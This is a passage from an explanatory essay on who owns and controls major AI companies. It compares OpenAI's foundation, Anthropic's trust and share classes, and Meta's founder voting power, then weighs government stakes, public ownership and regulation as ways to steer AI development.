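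The foundation has since become the largest charity in the United States by assets. At the end of 2025 its shares were worth $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of those assets. By December 2026 it had approved another $1 billion over eight months, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It has also pledged $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks, without setting a date.

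### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 with a special share, Class T. The trust has no claim on profits, but it elects and can remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. The trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, have no financial stake in the company. They appoint their own successors, so neither shareholders nor the public can vote them out.

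The filing describes five classes of shares, and no class has both a claim on profits and a deciding vote.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few specified matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
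| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
| T | The trust | No | Four of seven directors |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most shareholder questions. Because the founders' single share carries more votes than all Class A shares combined, Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each in a sale completed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026).

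Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the profits but still 50.1% of the general vote. Their special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the founders' company. Unless most of them agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

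Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic's stock and have no general vote, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). But Google and other investors also supply Anthropic with chips or computing power, and their contracts determine when it can draw some of its financing and what happens if it misses a payment. A supplier that Anthropic cannot replace has some power over the company even without a vote. Zinner has no evidence that any supplier has used this power to pressure Anthropic.

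The trust's power over a particular release is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If executives wanted to release a dangerous model and the board agreed, the trustees could advise against it or replace their four directors, but replacing them might take longer than the release. Anthropic's directors must balance the public benefit against profits even on safety questions, where OpenAI's must put the mission first. However, Anthropic's trustees, unlike OpenAI's foundation, gain nothing from a higher share price.

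It is also unclear how secure the trust is. Anthropic explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The blogger loops notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the trust agreement is not public. Mowshowitz concludes from the new filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, final control belongs to the people who work at Anthropic, most of whom also own stock.

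### Founder control at Meta

Meta, which develops its own AI models, gives its founder control through ordinary arithmetic. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares ten. If a founder owns a fraction *x* of the company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one-vote shares, the founder's share of the votes is

10*x* / (10*x* + 1 − *x*).

The founder has a majority of the votes once *x* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Mark Zuckerberg owned around 13% of Meta in 2025. The formula gives him 60% of the votes, close to the actual 61%. Unlike Anthropic's founders, Zuckerberg could not give away most of his stock and keep control.

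For years, shareholders tried to use Meta's annual meetings to raise concerns about children's safety, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Outside shareholders bore most of the cost of decisions they could not change.

But investors don't always lose money by giving up votes. Lichtenberg cites calculations by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who looked at technology companies that have gone public since 1980. In the three years after listing, those with several classes of shares did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks, and those with a single class did 2.4 points worse. This may be because successful founders are better able to demand such terms. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more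 than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the income | Shareholders, including Microsoft (27%) and the foundation (26%) | Holders of Class A and Class N shares | All shareholders, equally per share |
| Who appoints the board | The foundation | The trust (four directors) and the founders (three) | Zuckerberg |
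| Who can stop a release | Executives, the board and the foundation's safety committee | Executives and the board | Executives, led by Zuckerberg, and the board |
| Who can change these rules | The company, if the foundation approves and gives California notice of major changes | The board and the founders; founders and employees can overrule the trust, in Mowshowitz's reading | The board and Zuckerberg |

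Users, people in other countries and workers whom AI replaces have no vote in any column. The foundation and the trust are supposed to act for these groups, much like the guardians that some philosophers propose for future generations, but these groups cannot dismiss either one.

### Governments as shareholders

Governments could become shareholders in these companies, and some have started to. In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, using money it had already awarded as grants. Intel described the investment as passive. The public may profit if the shares rise, but the government took no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

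Two months earlier, by contrast, the government had received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel. The share pays nothing but lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad. Chinese state bodies have used a similar method with ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models. In 2021 they bought 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

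State investment funds' stakes in AI companies mostly give them a share of the financial returns and little control. Qatar's fund invested in Anthropic in September 2025, and Singapore's GIC helped lead a $30 billion investment round in February 2026. Like other outside investors, they cannot outvote the founders. Citizens of Qatar and Singapore may benefit through their governments' budgets, as Norwegians do from their oil fund.

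OpenAI could give the US government a 5% stake, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). At the end of 2025, when the 26% stake held by OpenAI's foundation was worth $140 billion, 5% would have been worth about $27 billion, or roughly $80 per American. Ordinary shares would not let the government appoint any directors, because only the foundation can do that. Creating a special class of shares with votes for directors would generally require the foundation's approval.

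Senator Bernie Sanders has gone much further, with a plan for the public to own 50% of each of the largest AI companies. Even half the stock would not guarantee control. If the government owned every Class A share in Anthropic, it would have 49.9% of the general vote and could elect none of the seven directors. To gain control, Congress would have to rewrite the company's charter as well as acquire the shares.

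| Public stake | Revenue | Votes or vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, about 10% (2025) | Dividends and any rise in the share price | Votes, but mostly pledged to the board's side |
| U.S. Steel golden share (2025) | None | Vetoes over certain decisions |
| Qatar and Singapore in Anthropic (2025–26) | Dividends and any rise in the share price | Too few to decide anything |
| OpenAI, 5% (reported in 2026) | Dividends and any rise in the share price | No power to appoint directors, unless the terms add it |
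| Sanders's plan, 50% (2026) | Half of all gains | Depends on whether the law also changes the charters |

### Public ownership without public control

The essay in Jacobin argues against other socialists, Ben Burgis and Dustin Guastella, who had praised Sanders's plan and called for nationalizing AI companies. It accepts that stock ownership matters but argues that the debate has mostly ignored who would then decide how to develop and use AI. It says the belief that state control would produce AI that reflects the popular will "borders on pure fantasy". Donald Trump has also argued for large public stakes, and the essay predicts that nationalization under his administration would only deepen the harm AI does.

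The Intel agreement supports this argument. Americans indirectly own a tenth of the company, but neither they nor Intel's workers gained any say in it. Supporters of nationalization can answer that voters can at least replace a government, whereas nobody can outvote Zuckerberg at Meta. That is a real advantage, but a weak one if people must judge AI policy, taxes, wars and everything else with one vote every few years.

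Cecilia Rikap, whom the essay cites approvingly, argues that nationalizing AI companies in the United States would wrong people abroad, because their data also went into the models. She wants international democratic control. Sanders's plan would do nothing for a worker in Manila unless Americans chose to share the proceeds.

Hertz reaches a similar conclusion about plans to share the income from AI. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income", and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI wants everyone to have access to powerful AI systems almost as a right. Neither plan gives the recipients any authority over the companies. Hertz also doubts that the money would come, because people with great wealth rarely volunteer to dilute their own share. Hertz compares expecting AI's owners to do so later to asking Victorian mill owners to invent the welfare state.

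OpenAI's history partly supports this. The company removed its profit caps before they had cost investors anything. The foundation did end up with a much larger stake than the one discussed in early 2025, but it got that stake during a review by two public officials who could have gone to court. The pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their shares is a better counterexample on money, since nobody forced them to make it. It still fits Hertz's main point, because the gift would transfer almost none of their power.

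Hertz's own proposals do not require public ownership. Governments and civil society would set the rules for AI. Much of the revenue would pay for care, education, the arts and local democracy, so that people could still contribute something. A levy on the largest AI and cloud companies would finance an international fund for the countries that automation hits hardest.

### Control without ownership

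Defenders of regulation argue that a government can direct a company without buying shares in it. California and Delaware own no shares in OpenAI, yet they preserved the foundation's power to appoint the board, made safety take priority over profit and secured regular meetings with the company's executives. OpenAI must also give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The US government paid $8.9 billion for its stake in Intel and gained less authority over that company than the two states have over OpenAI.

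The two states had unusual leverage, however, because OpenAI belonged to a charity. They could not have demanded the same of Meta. Legislatures can impose rules on every AI company, including those they could never afford to buy, but they first have to pass the laws despite the industry's lobbying and election spending. A regulator may also know less about a company than a director who attends its board meetings. Public ownership could help close that gap, but only if it came with a board seat or a right to information, and the Intel stake came with neither.

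Public ownership can also weaken a government's will to regulate. Japan's finance ministry oversees the tobacco business and holds the state's shares in Japan Tobacco, which amount to more than a third of the company. Health campaigners have long blamed this arrangement for the country's mild smoking rules. A government that owned half of an AI company might likewise hesitate to delay a profitable model.

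Taxes already create some of this conflict. The US government takes 21% of corporate profits. If it also owned a fraction *s* of a company, its total share of each dollar of profit would be

0.21 + 0.79*s*.

A 5% stake would raise this share to 25%, which is unlikely to change anyone's judgment about safety. A 50% stake would raise it to about 60%. The more a government relied on AI profits to pay its citizens, the more a pause would cost it, whether the money came from taxes or dividends. The recipients might oppose a pause too, since it could reduce their payments. A government could limit the problem by separating the officials who manage its shares from those who decide on safety, but both would answer to the same cabinet.

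Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* proposes that governments build their own models instead of buying into private companies. A public agency would offer these models to everyone, and they would compete with private models as a public health plan might compete with private insurers. Citizens could then influence what goes into the training data and who gets access when computing power is scarce, and private companies would have to match the public model's price and standards. The government would receive no dividends from private companies and no votes in them. Those companies could still release whatever they liked, so the government would also need to regulate dangerous models.
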